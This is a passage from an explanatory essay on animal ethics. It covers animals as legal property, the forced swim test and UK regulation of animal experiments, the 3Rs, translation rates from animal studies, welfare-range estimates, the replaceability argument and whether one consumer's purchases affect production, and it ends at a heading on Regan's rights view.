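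In *Animals, Property, and the Law* (1995), the American legal scholar Gary Francione argued that owners' interests nearly always prevail over animals' because the law is weighing a person against that person's property. Courts start by assuming that owners may use their animals and generally know best how to do so. Suffering then counts as unnecessary only if it serves no accepted use, as when a farmer lets a herd starve. On this view, welfare law mostly stops owners from wasting animals. Francione concludes that animals need a right not to be property.

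The rules for pigs support him. English farmers may dock piglets' tails only if they have first tried to prevent biting by improving the animals' conditions, and biting continues. This rule is meant to make docking a last resort, yet most British piglets still lose part of their tails. Docking is "necessary" only if we assume that the pigs must stay in crowded or barren pens. The case for docking lambs is stronger because flies also attack sheep in open fields, but it doesn't justify docking them without pain relief. Independent advisers have reported to the government on the subject three times since 1994.

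Other laws are harder for Francione to explain. Britain banned sow stalls although they were profitable, and in 2000 Parliament outlawed fur farming. Few fur farms were left by then, so that ban cost little, but the pig industry was large. These bans show that owners' interests do not always win and that the law can heavily protect property from its owners, as it does when it forbids them to demolish listed buildings.

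Ownership also cannot be the whole explanation, because animals without owners often fare worse. A wild herring belongs to nobody until someone catches it, and it has less legal protection than almost any farmed pig. People want to eat both animals, and neither can vote. Abolishing property in animals would change neither fact. It would, however, make commercial animal farming nearly impossible, so a legislature willing to do it would already have to be willing to give up most meat.

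## Can animals be similar enough to test on and different enough to use?

British and European law allows an experiment on animals only if its expected benefits justify the harm to them. The more the animals resemble people, the more likely the results are to apply to human patients. But the resemblance also tends to increase the harm, which makes the experiment harder to defend.

### The similarity dilemma

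Singer posed this question as a dilemma in *Animal Liberation*. Either an animal is not like us, in which case we learn nothing about ourselves by experimenting on it, or it is like us, in which case we should not do to it what we would find outrageous to do to a person. James Rachels applied the argument in *Created from Animals* (1990) to the work of Harry Harlow, an American psychologist who reared infant monkeys in isolation to study the effects of losing a mother. The monkeys rocked back and forth, bit themselves and grew up unable to live normally with others. Rachels pointed out that defenders of this research had to stress the similarities between monkeys and children to show that it was useful, and the differences to show that it was permissible.

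In *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, the philosophers LaFollette and Shanks (1996) focused on whether such research is useful. They concluded that animals are often poor guides to the causes of human disease. This surprised them because researchers usually justify animal experiments by saying that the experiments reveal those causes.

Science and ethics don't always depend on the same similarities, though the dilemma assumes they do. When Frederick Banting and Charles Best developed insulin in the 1920s, they needed dogs because a dog's pancreas controls blood sugar much as a human's does. Someone can accept this similarity and still hold that dogs matter less because they cannot reason. That position is consistent, but it needs an argument that reason is what matters morally, and the arguments for drawing such a line between all humans and all animals have serious problems.

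The dilemma is harder to escape when scientists study suffering itself. A researcher cannot claim that a mouse's despair teaches us about human despair and also deny that the mouse feels despair. Defenders of such research therefore can't reject claim 1, that many tested animals have minds that matter. This doesn't show that the research is wrong, because they can still say that the mouse's despair counts for less or that the benefit justifies it.

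### The forced swim test

In the forced swim test, a researcher puts a mouse in a container of water too deep to stand in, with no way out. The mouse swims and tries to escape, but eventually it mostly floats, moving only enough to keep its head above water. The NSW Animal Research Review Panel's *The forced swim test in rats and mice* describes a single six-minute session in which the researcher records how long the mouse stays immobile during the last four minutes.

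Roger Porsolt and his colleagues introduced the test in 1977, using rats. According to *From Struggling (With) Screening Tests to Mouse Models of Depression‐Relevant Neurobehavioral States*, each rat spent 15 minutes in the water and another five minutes the next day. Rats that received antidepressants between the two swims floated less in the second. Porsolt's team called the floating "behavioural despair", as if the rat had given up hope. Some researchers still interpret it this way, as in the 2026 mouse study *Prenatal alcohol exposure induces anxiety and depressive-like behaviors*.

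Others think floating is a sensible way to cope, since it saves energy when an animal cannot escape. The Animals in Science Committee's *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023), written for British ministers, notes that no scientific evidence links any behaviour in the test to any aspect of human depression. Antidepressants usually take weeks to help patients, yet they change how rodents behave in the water within a day. The results also vary with the strain of animal and the conditions of the test. In the licences the committee reviewed, the water temperature ranged from 16 to 30 °C, with little explanation.

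The test might still be useful for finding new drugs. A screening test can work even if nobody knows why, as long as it picks out the drugs that help patients. Published studies show that every licensed class of antidepressant reduces floating. But those are all known kinds of drug. A drug that works in a new way might fail the test, and a company might then abandon something that would have helped people. This is a serious limitation, because new kinds of drug are what depression researchers most need.

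The dilemma therefore applies differently to each use of the test. If floating is despair, the test is relevant to depression, but only because the researcher has deliberately driven a mouse to despair. If floating is a way of coping, it reveals much less about depression, though the mouse may still be frightened. Screening drugs doesn't require the mouse to be depressed, but research on stress requires it to be under real stress. The University of Bristol's *Forced swim test case study* defends this use on the ground that stress contributes to major depression. That defence works only if mice and people respond to stress in similar ways.

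### When only the body needs to be similar

Most safety tests require an animal's body to react as a human body would, but whether the animal suffers doesn't affect the result. For decades, manufacturers checked injectable medicines for fever-causing contaminants by injecting rabbits and taking their temperature. The test relies on the rabbit's immune system, so defenders of the test can accept everything critics say about the rabbit's mind and still consider the result useful.

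Such tests can still be much worse for a mouse than six minutes in water. The UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) describes how manufacturers traditionally measured the strength of botulinum toxin, a poison doctors use to treat muscle spasms and smooth wrinkles. The manufacturers gave it to groups of up to 100 mice to find the dose that killed half of them, and the mice died of asphyxiation over three or four days.

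When suffering is a side effect, scientists can try to remove it. They can end a poisoning test when an animal shows signs that predict death, instead of waiting for it to die, or they can test on cells, which feel nothing. In stress research, distress can be part of what the experiment requires, so a forced swim that caused the mouse no distress would be useless.

### Replacement, reduction and refinement

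Research ethics has a standard answer to the problem of harm. In *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed three principles, which scientists now call the 3Rs:

- **Replacement** means using a method without animals, or at least without animals that can feel, wherever it would answer the question.
- **Reduction** means using no more animals than a reliable result requires.
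- **Refinement** means changing the procedure, and the animals' housing and care, so that they suffer less.

*Forced swim test* (2024), from Britain's national centre for the 3Rs (NC3Rs), suggests measuring how much a rodent prefers sugar water to plain water, instead of making it swim. This would be a refinement, and it might also be better science, because loss of pleasure is a core symptom of depression.

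The principles can conflict. A shorter swim is easier on each mouse, but it may produce less reliable scores, so researchers may need more mice. The 3Rs also don't cover whether the research is worth doing. A researcher could follow all three and still make animals suffer to answer a trivial question, if only an animal experiment could answer it.

### Weighing harm against benefit

EU Directive 2010/63 therefore adds a harm-benefit assessment. Before a project begins, a national authority must decide whether its expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals. The authority also classes each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery", meaning the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic. British law requires a similar assessment. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that the researcher, the programme of work and the laboratory each need a licence, and that about 13,000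 people hold a personal licence (Parallel Parliament, *Animals in Science Regulation Unit*, 2026).

Suppose a British team applies to put genetically altered mice through the forced swim test to find out whether the alteration makes them depressed. Official guidance classes the harm as moderate because the mouse cannot escape, and as severe if it has to swim to exhaustion. The team could dry and warm the mice afterwards but could not remove the distress. Nobody has shown that floating indicates depression, so the experiment probably couldn't answer the team's question. The Animals in Science Committee recommended rejecting applications like this one. It judged other uses of the test by their benefit, since the mouse's experience is much the same in all of them.

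| Purpose of the test | What has to be true for it to help | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling depression | Floating reflects a state like depression | Reject |
| Studying anxiety | Floating reflects anxiety | Reject |
| Screening antidepressants | Drugs that help patients also reduce floating | May be justifiable |
| Studying stress | The animal's stress resembles the relevant human kind | May be justifiable |

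The Home Office stopped licensing the test as a model of depression in March 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025). In its November 2025 strategy, the UK government said it expected the regulator to presume that the test fails the harm-benefit assessment. The committee had reviewed 18 licences that allowed the test. Only three were still active when the strategy came out, and they end by 2028. NHMRC, Australia's medical research council, notes that several drug companies, including AbbVie and Pfizer, have stopped using the test.

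The committee's review also showed how rough these assessments can be. Many licences listed the swim test as one of several options without specifying whether researchers would use it, and few gave the number of animals it would involve, which is needed to weigh the harm properly.

The benefits are even harder to estimate. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Util-izing Animals*, point out that the harm to the animals is certain while the benefit is only possible. It can be rational to give up $10 for a 10% chance of $200, because that chance is worth $20 on average. In research, though, the probability of success is usually unknown, and the animals are harmed while others stand to gain. They add that a fair assessment would count only the benefits that no other method could provide and subtract the harm caused by misleading results. In their view, misleading animal models probably delayed effective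 measures against polio by twenty years.

### Six principles for animal research

The American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia proposed a fuller set of rules in *Principles of Animal Research Ethics* (2020). Three principles concern the benefit to society and three concern the animals' welfare.

1. No ethically acceptable alternative to using animals can answer the question.
2. The expected benefits to society outweigh the costs and risks to society.
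3. The remaining benefit is valuable enough to justify the harm to the animals.
4. Researchers cause no harm that the study doesn't need.
5. They meet the animals' basic needs, unless the study justifiably requires otherwise.
6. They do not make animals endure severe suffering for long, except perhaps in extraordinary cases.

The second principle makes bad science an ethical problem even apart from the harm to animals, because a misleading experiment wastes money and may expose patients to a useless drug. The sixth sets a limit that even a large benefit would not normally override. The EU directive has a similar limit on severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, but it lets governments make exceptions.

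None of these rules would make sense if animals felt nothing. The legal definition of a regulated procedure, which the Home Office repeats in its annual statistics, refers to pain, suffering and distress. Weighing suffering against benefits assumes that suffering matters, and LaFollette and Shanks make the same point about Cohen, who denied that animals have rights but still weighed their pain against the benefits of research.

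The dispute is about how much an animal's distress should count, and the official rules don't set a figure. Two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same application and both say they had carried out the required assessment. One who counted a mouse's distress as a thousandth of a person's would approve nearly any promising experiment, while one who counted it equally would refuse many of them.

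### How often do animal results apply to people?

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 54 diseases to measure how often treatments tested on animals go on to help patients. It looked at 281 therapies first tested on animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached a human study of some kind, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval.

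These figures imply that about one in eight therapies that reached a randomised trial gained approval. Animal studies had evidently not filtered out most of the failures. The results were worst for mental health, where none of the 16 therapies gained approval, and best for cancer, where three of 15 did. Both groups are too small to give a precise rate.

Ineichen and colleagues also report an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. The figure is a ratio, not the percentage of cases in which the two agreed. For each of 62 therapies, the researchers divided the share of human studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results, and then averaged across therapies. Suppose one drug succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human ones, while another does the reverse. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average to 1 on the logarithmic scale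 that such analyses use, although animals were a poor guide to both drugs. The 86% therefore shows that human studies were positive nearly as often as animal studies, not that animal results reliably predict human ones.

Early human studies can be misleading too. Across the same therapies, 79% of animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that poor design inflated the early results in both animals and people. For example, scientists often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. Better experiments on the same species might raise the approval rate.

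Defenders of animal research reply that the approval rate is the wrong measure. An animal study that stops a dangerous drug from reaching volunteers is useful, but it counts as a failure. More than half of British animal experiments are basic research, which seldom aims to test a particular therapy. The UK government gives the example of the breast cancer drug Herceptin. Scientists discovered the protein it targets in rat tumours, and later made antibodies against that protein in mice and hamsters. Research on rodents also showed that a molecule called TNF drives inflammation in arthritic joints, which led to a very effective group of drugs. Ineichen and colleagues agree that their figures leave out such indirect benefits.

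The reply is right about what the 5% measures, but a few famous successes do not show how often animal research succeeds or what scientists could have learned without it. Deciding which approvals to credit to animal research is also hard. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of rodent studies of acute injuries, classified 83 drugs that had reached human trials. Three were clear successes, meaning new drugs approved for the injury studied in rodents. Another 29, including statins, had approval for other uses, and the injury studies may have contributed nothing to those approvals.

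According to *The 5% Problem*, another 2026 review, some scientists cite the 5% as proof that animal research has failed, others defend animals as indispensable in particular fields, and many mention the figure and keep using animals. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the average animal test of a new therapy is a weak guide to whether patients will benefit. A licence should therefore depend on what the particular experiment can show, not on the achievements of animal research in general.

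### Non-animal methods and their limits

The main alternatives to animals are human cells, miniature tissues grown from them, small devices that imitate organs, and computer models. Some already do better than animals at specific tasks. The UK government describes a test of 62 drugs and reference compounds in which a computer model of human heart cells predicted dangerous heart rhythms with 89% accuracy, compared with at most 75% in earlier animal studies.

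American regulations have become more open to such methods. On 21 September 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), announced a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests". The new wording clarifies that a company can use non-animal evidence, where appropriate, to show that a drug is safe enough to try in people. The rule doesn't ban animal studies or change how much evidence a company needs.

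The UK strategy sets targets for particular tests, and they become less ambitious as the biology becomes more complicated.

| Animal test | UK target |
|---|---|
| Rabbit test for fever-causing contaminants | Non-animal methods only by the end of 2025 |
| Skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy | Non-animal methods only by the end of 2026 |
| Strength of botulinum toxin | Non-animal methods by the end of 2027, with rare exceptions |
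| Fish poisoning tests for registered industrial chemicals | Replacement by the end of 2028 |
| Separate heart-safety studies on dogs and monkeys | At least 50% fewer animals by 2030 |
| Hormone disruption in fish | Fewer tests, through new official guidance by the end of 2035 |

The EU adopted a formal plan in 2026 for phasing out animal tests in chemical safety, according to Humane World for Animals' *EU roadmap on safety testing reinforces shift towards animal-free science*. The plan does not cover most medical research.

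Tests on cells in a dish can show whether a chemical irritates skin, but they cannot yet show what two years of exposure does to a whole body, or how a drug affects a developing foetus. Regulators have validated only a few alternatives for specific purposes. Companies have often been unwilling to invest in a method until regulators accept it, which regulators have not done until companies show that it works. Even a good method may save few animals until other countries accept it, because a company that sells worldwide will run the animal test if one large market still requires it.

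### Are the reasons ethical or scientific?

The FDA justifies its rule on scientific grounds, saying the newer methods may better predict how medicines affect people. The UK strategy cites animal welfare, better science and a market for non-animal methods that could be worth $29.4 billion by 2030. When the British government accepted the committee's advice on the swim test, Sharpe promised "better protections for animals and better science" in *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom responding to the ASC*.

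In a harm-benefit assessment, a scientific finding can be part of an ethical argument. The swim test's poor validity counts against licensing it because the mouse's distress needs a justification. If mice did not matter, a worthless test would still waste money, but nobody would need a licence to run it.

When an animal test works well and nothing else can replace it, a purely scientific policy would keep the test, but an ethical objection would still apply. The UK strategy includes a promise to support well-justified animal research where no alternative exists. So in practice, British policy gives animals enough weight that scientists must use an equally good alternative when there is one, but usually not enough that they must give up valuable knowledge.

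Campaigners who argue that animals are poor models of human disease can persuade people who care little about mice, but better models would weaken their argument. Scientists already insert human genes into mice to make them more useful for studying human disease. If scientists produced a mouse that became depressed in the way people do, the scientific objection to using it would largely disappear, but the ethical objection would be stronger.

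## What follows if animals' interests count equally with ours?

British and European law requires officials to weigh a mouse's distress against the benefits of an experiment, but it doesn't specify how much the distress counts. Singer holds that it counts exactly as much as equally bad distress in a person. He combines this principle of equal consideration with utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever leads to the greatest total welfare. Someone could accept the principle and reject utilitarianism, for example by holding that nobody may inflict agony on one being to benefit others. Singer allows this if the benefits are great enough, so his verdict on a practice depends on how large the gains and losses are.

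### Adding up the gains and losses

Broiler chickens spend several weeks crowded in a shed, and many develop painful legs. People get cheap meat that they enjoy, and farmers and slaughterhouse workers earn a living. People who gave up chicken would eat something else, so only the extra enjoyment they get from chicken counts. Workers who lost their jobs would be harmed, but many would find other work, whereas a new flock enters the same conditions every couple of months. Singer concludes that intensive farming sacrifices animals' most important interests for much smaller human ones.

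Governments rarely give animals' interests equal weight when they add up a policy's costs and benefits. Economists usually value animal welfare by what people are willing to pay for it. *Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what this leaves out with an American programme that vaccinates wild foxes and raccoons against rabies. Official assessments count the savings for people, pets and livestock but not the benefit to the foxes, because nobody pays for the programme on their behalf. Equal consideration would add that benefit to the total.

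The same reasoning can favour an animal experiment, because treating a serious disease matters far more than eating a tastier meal. In a 2006 BBC documentary, the neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told Singer that experiments on about 100 monkeys had led to a treatment that helped some 40,000 people with Parkinson's disease. Singer agreed that, on those figures, the experiments were justified.

Budolfson and colleagues show how an ethics committee could calculate the smallest benefit that would justify an experiment. In their invented case, researchers would use 20 chimpanzees, with a 10% chance of finding a drug that cures a third of the people who take it. Each cure is worth three years of healthy life. The experiment harms each chimpanzee as much as losing eight good years of life would, and a good year for a chimpanzee is worth 0.85 of a good year for a human.

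- Cost: 20 × 8 × 0.85 = 136 healthy human years
- Expected benefit each year, if X people take the drug: 0.10 × 1/3 × 3 × X = 0.1X healthy human years

The benefit recurs every year. If each year's benefit counts 5% less than the previous year's, the benefits total 2X, so the experiment passes if more than 68 people a year would take the drug.

That is a low bar for doing something terrible to 20 chimpanzees, and the calculation would not protect people much better. If researchers used 20 humans instead, the harm would rise to 160 years, and the experiment would be justified if it helped more than 80 patients a year. A utilitarian can also count the fear that such experiments would cause among everyone else, which would raise the harm considerably. But many people think that this is the wrong explanation of why researchers may not use humans, and some of them conclude that animals too need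 protection that no total benefit can override.

### How intensely can a pig or a shrimp feel?

Equal consideration means giving equal weight to equally strong interests, but it doesn't establish whether a hen's broken bone hurts as much as a person's. Lit Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle?* points out that people who accept the principle can still disagree about whether an elephant has more at stake than an ant.

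Researchers try to answer this question by estimating animals' welfare ranges. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel, compared with a human's. The most detailed estimates come from a project that Rethink Priorities began in 2021, which became the book *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers began with theories of what feelings are for. Feelings may tell an animal what is good or bad for it, help it compare its options, or help it learn. An animal that thinks, decides and responds emotionally in more complex ways might be capable of more intense feelings. The researchers searched the literature on 11 farmed species for around a hundred signs of such complexity. One sign was learning to stop doing something that no longer brings a reward.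 They then used several models to turn the results into scores, and combined the models in a computer simulation.

Some animals can see a light flickering too fast for humans to notice, which might mean that they fit more experience into each second. The team gave this possibility some weight. It also lowered each estimate to reflect the chance that the animal isn't sentient. These are the figures it published in 2023, on a scale where a human is 1.

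| Animal | Middle estimate (median) | Low to high estimate (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The intervals are very wide. A shrimp's range could be zero, or larger than a human's if shrimps experience more in each second. Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and puts more trust in some rougher conclusions. For example, it is 65% confident that if farmed vertebrates are sentient, their ranges are within a factor of ten of ours. It also suspects that fish score lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied them less. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, states the main result without numbers: many farmed animals can probably feel pain that isn't much less intense than human pain.

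An animal's range describes how intensely it can feel at a given moment, not how long it lives, so a range of 0.332 for chickens doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives ten years has one-sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a person who lives to 80.

### What one chicken dinner costs the chicken

To put an animal's suffering on a human scale, one multiplies how long it lasts, how bad it is for that kind of animal, and the animal's welfare range. A broiler lives for about six weeks and provides roughly eight servings of meat, so each serving takes about five days of its life. Suppose that the bird spends those days, on average, a quarter of the way from a neutral state to the worst it can feel. Assume also that, for both chickens and people, the worst feelings are as bad as the best are good. The harm per serving is then:

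- at the middle estimate: 5 days × 0.25 × 0.332 = 0.415 days, or about 10 hours
- at the low estimate: 5 days × 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0025 days, or about 4 minutes
- at the high estimate: 5 days × 0.25 × 0.869 = 1.09 days, or about 26 hours

At the middle estimate, one serving does as much harm as taking ten hours of healthy life from a person. Hardly anyone could enjoy chicken that much more than the alternative. At the low estimate, the harm equals a loss of four minutes, and someone who loves chicken might well get that much extra enjoyment. The figure of a quarter is also an assumption. Estimates of hours spent in pain could replace it, but only if researchers put the different levels of pain on one scale.

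### Objections to the estimates

The method used to compare animal and human welfare can change the result more than a hundredfold. Budolfson and colleagues suppose that a larger cage improves a hen's year by a quarter of a good hen-year. They convert this to human terms by comparing the number of forebrain neurons in chickens and humans, which gives a chicken a value of 0.0029 relative to a human's 1. If a healthy human year is worth $580,000, the improvement is worth about $420 per hen. With the middle estimate from Rethink Priorities in place of the neuron-based value, it is worth about $48,000.

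*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* argues that four choices in the project's method each favoured animals. The scoring is one reason for suspicion. When researchers score animals on a long list of yes-or-no traits, an animal with a third of the traits gets roughly a third of the marks, and no animal with even a few of them can score as low as a millionth. A comparison of neuron counts would give a shrimp about a millionth. The researchers did include a model based on neurons, which helps explain why the low estimates for pigs and chickens are so close to zero, but they rejected neuron counts as the only measure. Budolfson and colleagues add that the abilities that matter don't increase in proportion to the total number of neurons.

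Rethink Priorities also lowered an animal's score when evidence was missing, which works against animals that nobody has studied. Its reliance on published research still led to bees scoring higher than salmon. The team itself finds this implausible but saw no way to correct it without being arbitrary. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far but thinks many people rely on its figures too confidently.

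*Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023) identifies a problem that more data may not solve. If one animal reacts more strongly to an injury than another, it may feel more pain, or it may express the same pain more strongly. Either explanation fits the same measurements, so researchers can only choose between them by assuming that the two animals are similar in some respect. That assumption is harder to justify when the animals are less alike.

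The estimates also assume hedonism, which counts only pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Someone who thinks friendship or achievement matters in itself will say that humans have much more to gain and lose. In *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates*, Rethink Priorities replies that feelings are a large part of welfare on almost any theory, so changing the theory would probably alter the estimates by less than a factor of ten. In *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, Dusel and Wieck (2025) report the opposite objection, that hedonism may favour humans because mental states matter a great deal to them but may matter less to other species, which could have other goods.

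The philosopher Tatjana Višak doubts that species differ in their capacity for welfare. On her view, a hen who has everything that is good for a hen may be as well off as a person who has everything that is good for a person. According to a review of her book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that species differ in their mental abilities and questions only whether this affects how well off they can be, but her arguments are not decisive. If she is right, every sentient animal in the table should have a range of 1.

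Some decisions don't depend on which of these estimates is right. If cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per dozen, a year's eggs from one hen cost about $26 more. That is far less than $420, so replacing bad cages would be worth the cost even on neuron counts, and even if the improvement were only a tenth as large as Budolfson and colleagues suppose. *How important is animal welfare as an issue?* makes a similar calculation for a British plan to put welfare labels on meat and eggs. It assumes that labels would slightly improve the lives of about 12 million chickens at any one time, and gives chickens a value of 0.4. The benefit comes to around £44 billion a year, roughly a thousand times the economic and environmental effects counted in the government's assessment. The conclusion would hold even if the value for chickens were a hundred times smaller. The estimates matter much more to someone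 choosing between helping pigs and helping shrimps, because the order of priority can depend on figures that nobody knows.

### Killing an animal and replacing it

Everything so far concerns suffering. If a farmer gives a hen a good life, kills her painlessly and replaces her with an equally happy hen who would not otherwise have existed, total welfare is the same as if the first hen had lived on. Someone who cares only about total welfare therefore has no objection to the killing. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument.

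It developed from an older claim that farm animals benefit from being eaten, because otherwise nobody would breed them. The English writer Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." The English campaigner Henry Salt answered in his 1914 essay *Logic of the Larder*. He accepted that someone who already exists may be glad to be alive, but replied that this person has "the terra firma of existence to argue from". A pig that is never bred does not exist to miss out on life.

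Even if Salt is wrong about that, giving someone life doesn't entitle anyone to take it away. Parents, for example, may not kill their children. The claim also leaves out other animals. Without the chickens, some of the land used to grow their feed could support wild animals, whose lives might be better or worse.

Singer first rejected the replaceability argument but partly accepted it in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He argued that a being aware of itself as existing over time has desires about its future. Killing it frustrates those desires, and satisfying another being's desires doesn't make up for that. A being without this awareness has no such desires, so another can replace it. Singer thought at the time that this might be true of chickens and fish. Since equal consideration ignores species, the argument also seems to apply to newborn babies, apart from the effects on their parents and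 other people. Many critics see that as a reason to reject the argument altogether.

In *Eating Animals the Nice Way* (2008), McMahan argues that once a humanely farmed animal exists, the benefit of having created it is in the past and cannot justify killing it now. One has to compare what the animal would lose by dying with what people would gain by eating it instead of plants. A healthy young cow would lose years of good life, while the people would gain some pleasant meals, so the cow's interest is greater.

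He tests this with an imaginary breed of animal whose genes cause it to die painlessly just when its meat is at its best. It seems permissible to breed such animals, give them good lives and eat them when they die. Yet they would live no longer than animals that a humane farmer kills at the same age. If the imaginary practice is acceptable, a defender of humane farming can ask why the real one is worse. On McMahan's argument, it is worse because the farmer takes a future from an animal that would otherwise have had one. But this makes the wrong depend on the act of killing, so someone who judges practices only by the lives they produce will not see a difference.

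In *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), Višak argues that creating a happy animal cannot make up for killing another. She claims that existence cannot be better for an animal than never existing, because an animal that never exists has no level of welfare to compare. On her version of utilitarianism, people should maximise the welfare of those who exist or will exist regardless of the choice being made. The first hen's lost years then count as a loss, and the second hen's happiness cannot cancel it because that happiness is no reason to create her.

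Her view avoids replaceability but has difficulty explaining why it is wrong to create an animal that will only suffer. If a good life doesn't benefit the animal created, it seems that a wretched life doesn't harm it. The rival view, which counts every happy life that people could create as a gain, has the unwelcome implication that an enormous number of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of very good ones. Budolfson and colleagues note that attempts to avoid this conclusion create further problems. No answer is generally accepted, so utilitarianism does not clearly establish that painless killing is harmless or that it is wrong.

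### Which farms could the argument cover?

The replaceability argument applies only if the animals' lives are good overall, their deaths are nearly painless and new animals take their place. A herd of cattle or sheep that grazes outdoors, gets pain relief for operations and dies on the farm might qualify. So might a small flock of hens of a healthy breed. Small farms do not automatically qualify. Budolfson and colleagues cite evidence that welfare is sometimes considerably worse on small farms, because large ones often have better systems for noticing and treating illness.

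The argument cannot cover standard broiler sheds, battery cages or farms that confine sows in crates. If the animals there have lives that are worse than nothing, replacing them repeats the harm. People disagree about which lives are that bad, partly because animals cannot tell us what their lives are like. *How important is animal welfare as an issue?* describes a hypothetical offer of an extra year of existence at the end of a long human life, lived as a series of broilers, and rejects it. Thought experiments like this are weak evidence, since people are bad at imagining a chicken's experience. The birds' lameness and the hours they spend lying down are better evidence.

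The replaceability argument also cannot cover most fishing. People don't breed wild herring, so they cannot claim to have given the fish their lives, and death in a net or on a deck is rarely quick. Since most of the world's farmed animals live on factory farms, the argument could defend at most a small part of current meat production. Farmers who relied on it would have to charge more, so people would probably eat less meat.

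### Does one buyer make a difference?

Utilitarians judge an act by its effects, which makes it hard for them to condemn buying a chicken. The bird in the shop is already dead. If one shopper leaves it on the shelf, the shop will almost certainly order the same number next week.

The usual reply is that supermarkets and farms change their orders in large steps. Suppose a supplier reduces its order by 10,000 chickens each time sales fall by 10,000. Most shoppers who give up a chicken then change nothing, but one in 10,000 causes the whole reduction. A shopper who doesn't know how close sales are to the next step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that one:

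1/10,000 × 10,000 chickens = 1 chicken

On average, then, giving up one chicken prevents one chicken from being bred. Singer made this kind of argument in 1980, and Norcross and Kagan later defended versions of it.

Mark Budolfson, who led the cost-benefit paper, objects that real supply chains have too much slack for this. Shops throw away unsold meat, wholesalers keep stocks in freezers, and farmers consider feed prices and many other things when deciding how many birds to raise. Suppose a shop reduces its order only if weekly sales fall below 850 chickens, and sales nearly always lie between 900 and 950. A shopper who skips one chicken then has almost no chance of affecting the order. Budolfson accepts that a large boycott would reduce production, but he denies that each additional shopper can expect to have the boycott's average effect per participant.

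Budolfson's objection exposes a real gap in the argument, but slack can delay the effect without removing it. If customers keep giving up chicken, the shop's sales eventually approach 850, and one more lost sale causes a large reduction in its order. As long as orders follow sales in the long run, each purchase affects about one chicken on average, because many have no effect and a few have a large one. A shopper who knew that sales were at 920 could ignore that average, but shoppers almost never know this. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman argued in 2019 that businesses also have a strong reason to keep slack small, because unsold meat costs them money. The objection is most convincing for a single portion in a canteen that will throw the leftovers away, and much less convincing for a household that gives up chicken for twenty years.

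Buying one fewer chicken may also reduce production by less than one chicken, because lower demand lowers the price and other people then buy a little more. Economists use elasticities to measure how supply and demand respond to price. If a 1% rise in price makes producers supply *s*% more and buyers purchase *d*% less, giving up one unit reduces production by *s*/(*s* + *d*) units. For example, if *s* = 1.9 and *d* = 0.6, production falls by 1.9/2.5 = 0.76 units.

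The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk made such estimates for the United States in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011). They estimated that when a consumer gives up one unit, total consumption falls by 0.91 units for eggs, 0.76 for chicken, 0.74 for pork, 0.68 for beef and 0.56 for milk. Someone who gives up 25 chickens a year can therefore expect total consumption to fall by about 19. These figures show that falling prices cancel only part of the effect. They don't refute Budolfson, because economists estimate elasticities from changes across a whole market, and applying them to one shopper assumes that the averaging argument works.

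The food a buyer switches to can matter more than the exact elasticity. Replacing the meat from one cow takes well over a hundred chickens, and chickens raised for meat probably have worse lives than beef cattle. Someone who replaces beef with chicken for the sake of animals may therefore cause much more suffering. Whether avoiding meat does good or harm also depends on how the animals live. If a farm's animals have good lives, and creating good lives counts as a gain, refusing to buy its meat prevents some of that gain.

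Even on a pessimistic estimate, a serving of chicken from an ordinary shed does harm that needs justifying. At the middle welfare range, one serving did harm equal to the loss of about ten hours of healthy human life. Multiplying that by 0.76 for the price effect, and then by a tenth in case Budolfson is largely right, still leaves about 45 minutes. His objection does not apply to a catering manager who orders chicken for 200 schools, because a change in that order is large enough to affect how many chickens are raised.

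## What follows if animals have rights or claims of justice?

Many philosophers reject the utilitarian view that a large enough benefit can justify harming any individual. Those who also reject it for animals disagree about what gives an animal its claims, and so about what people may do to it.

Two cases help compare their theories. One is an ordinary broiler farm, which sends crowded and often lame chickens to slaughter at about six weeks. The other is a toxicity test in which researchers give healthy mice rising doses of a new drug, making some of them ill, and then kill them all to examine their organs. The drug is likely to help patients, and no animal-free method would show which doses are safe.

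### Regan and the respect principle

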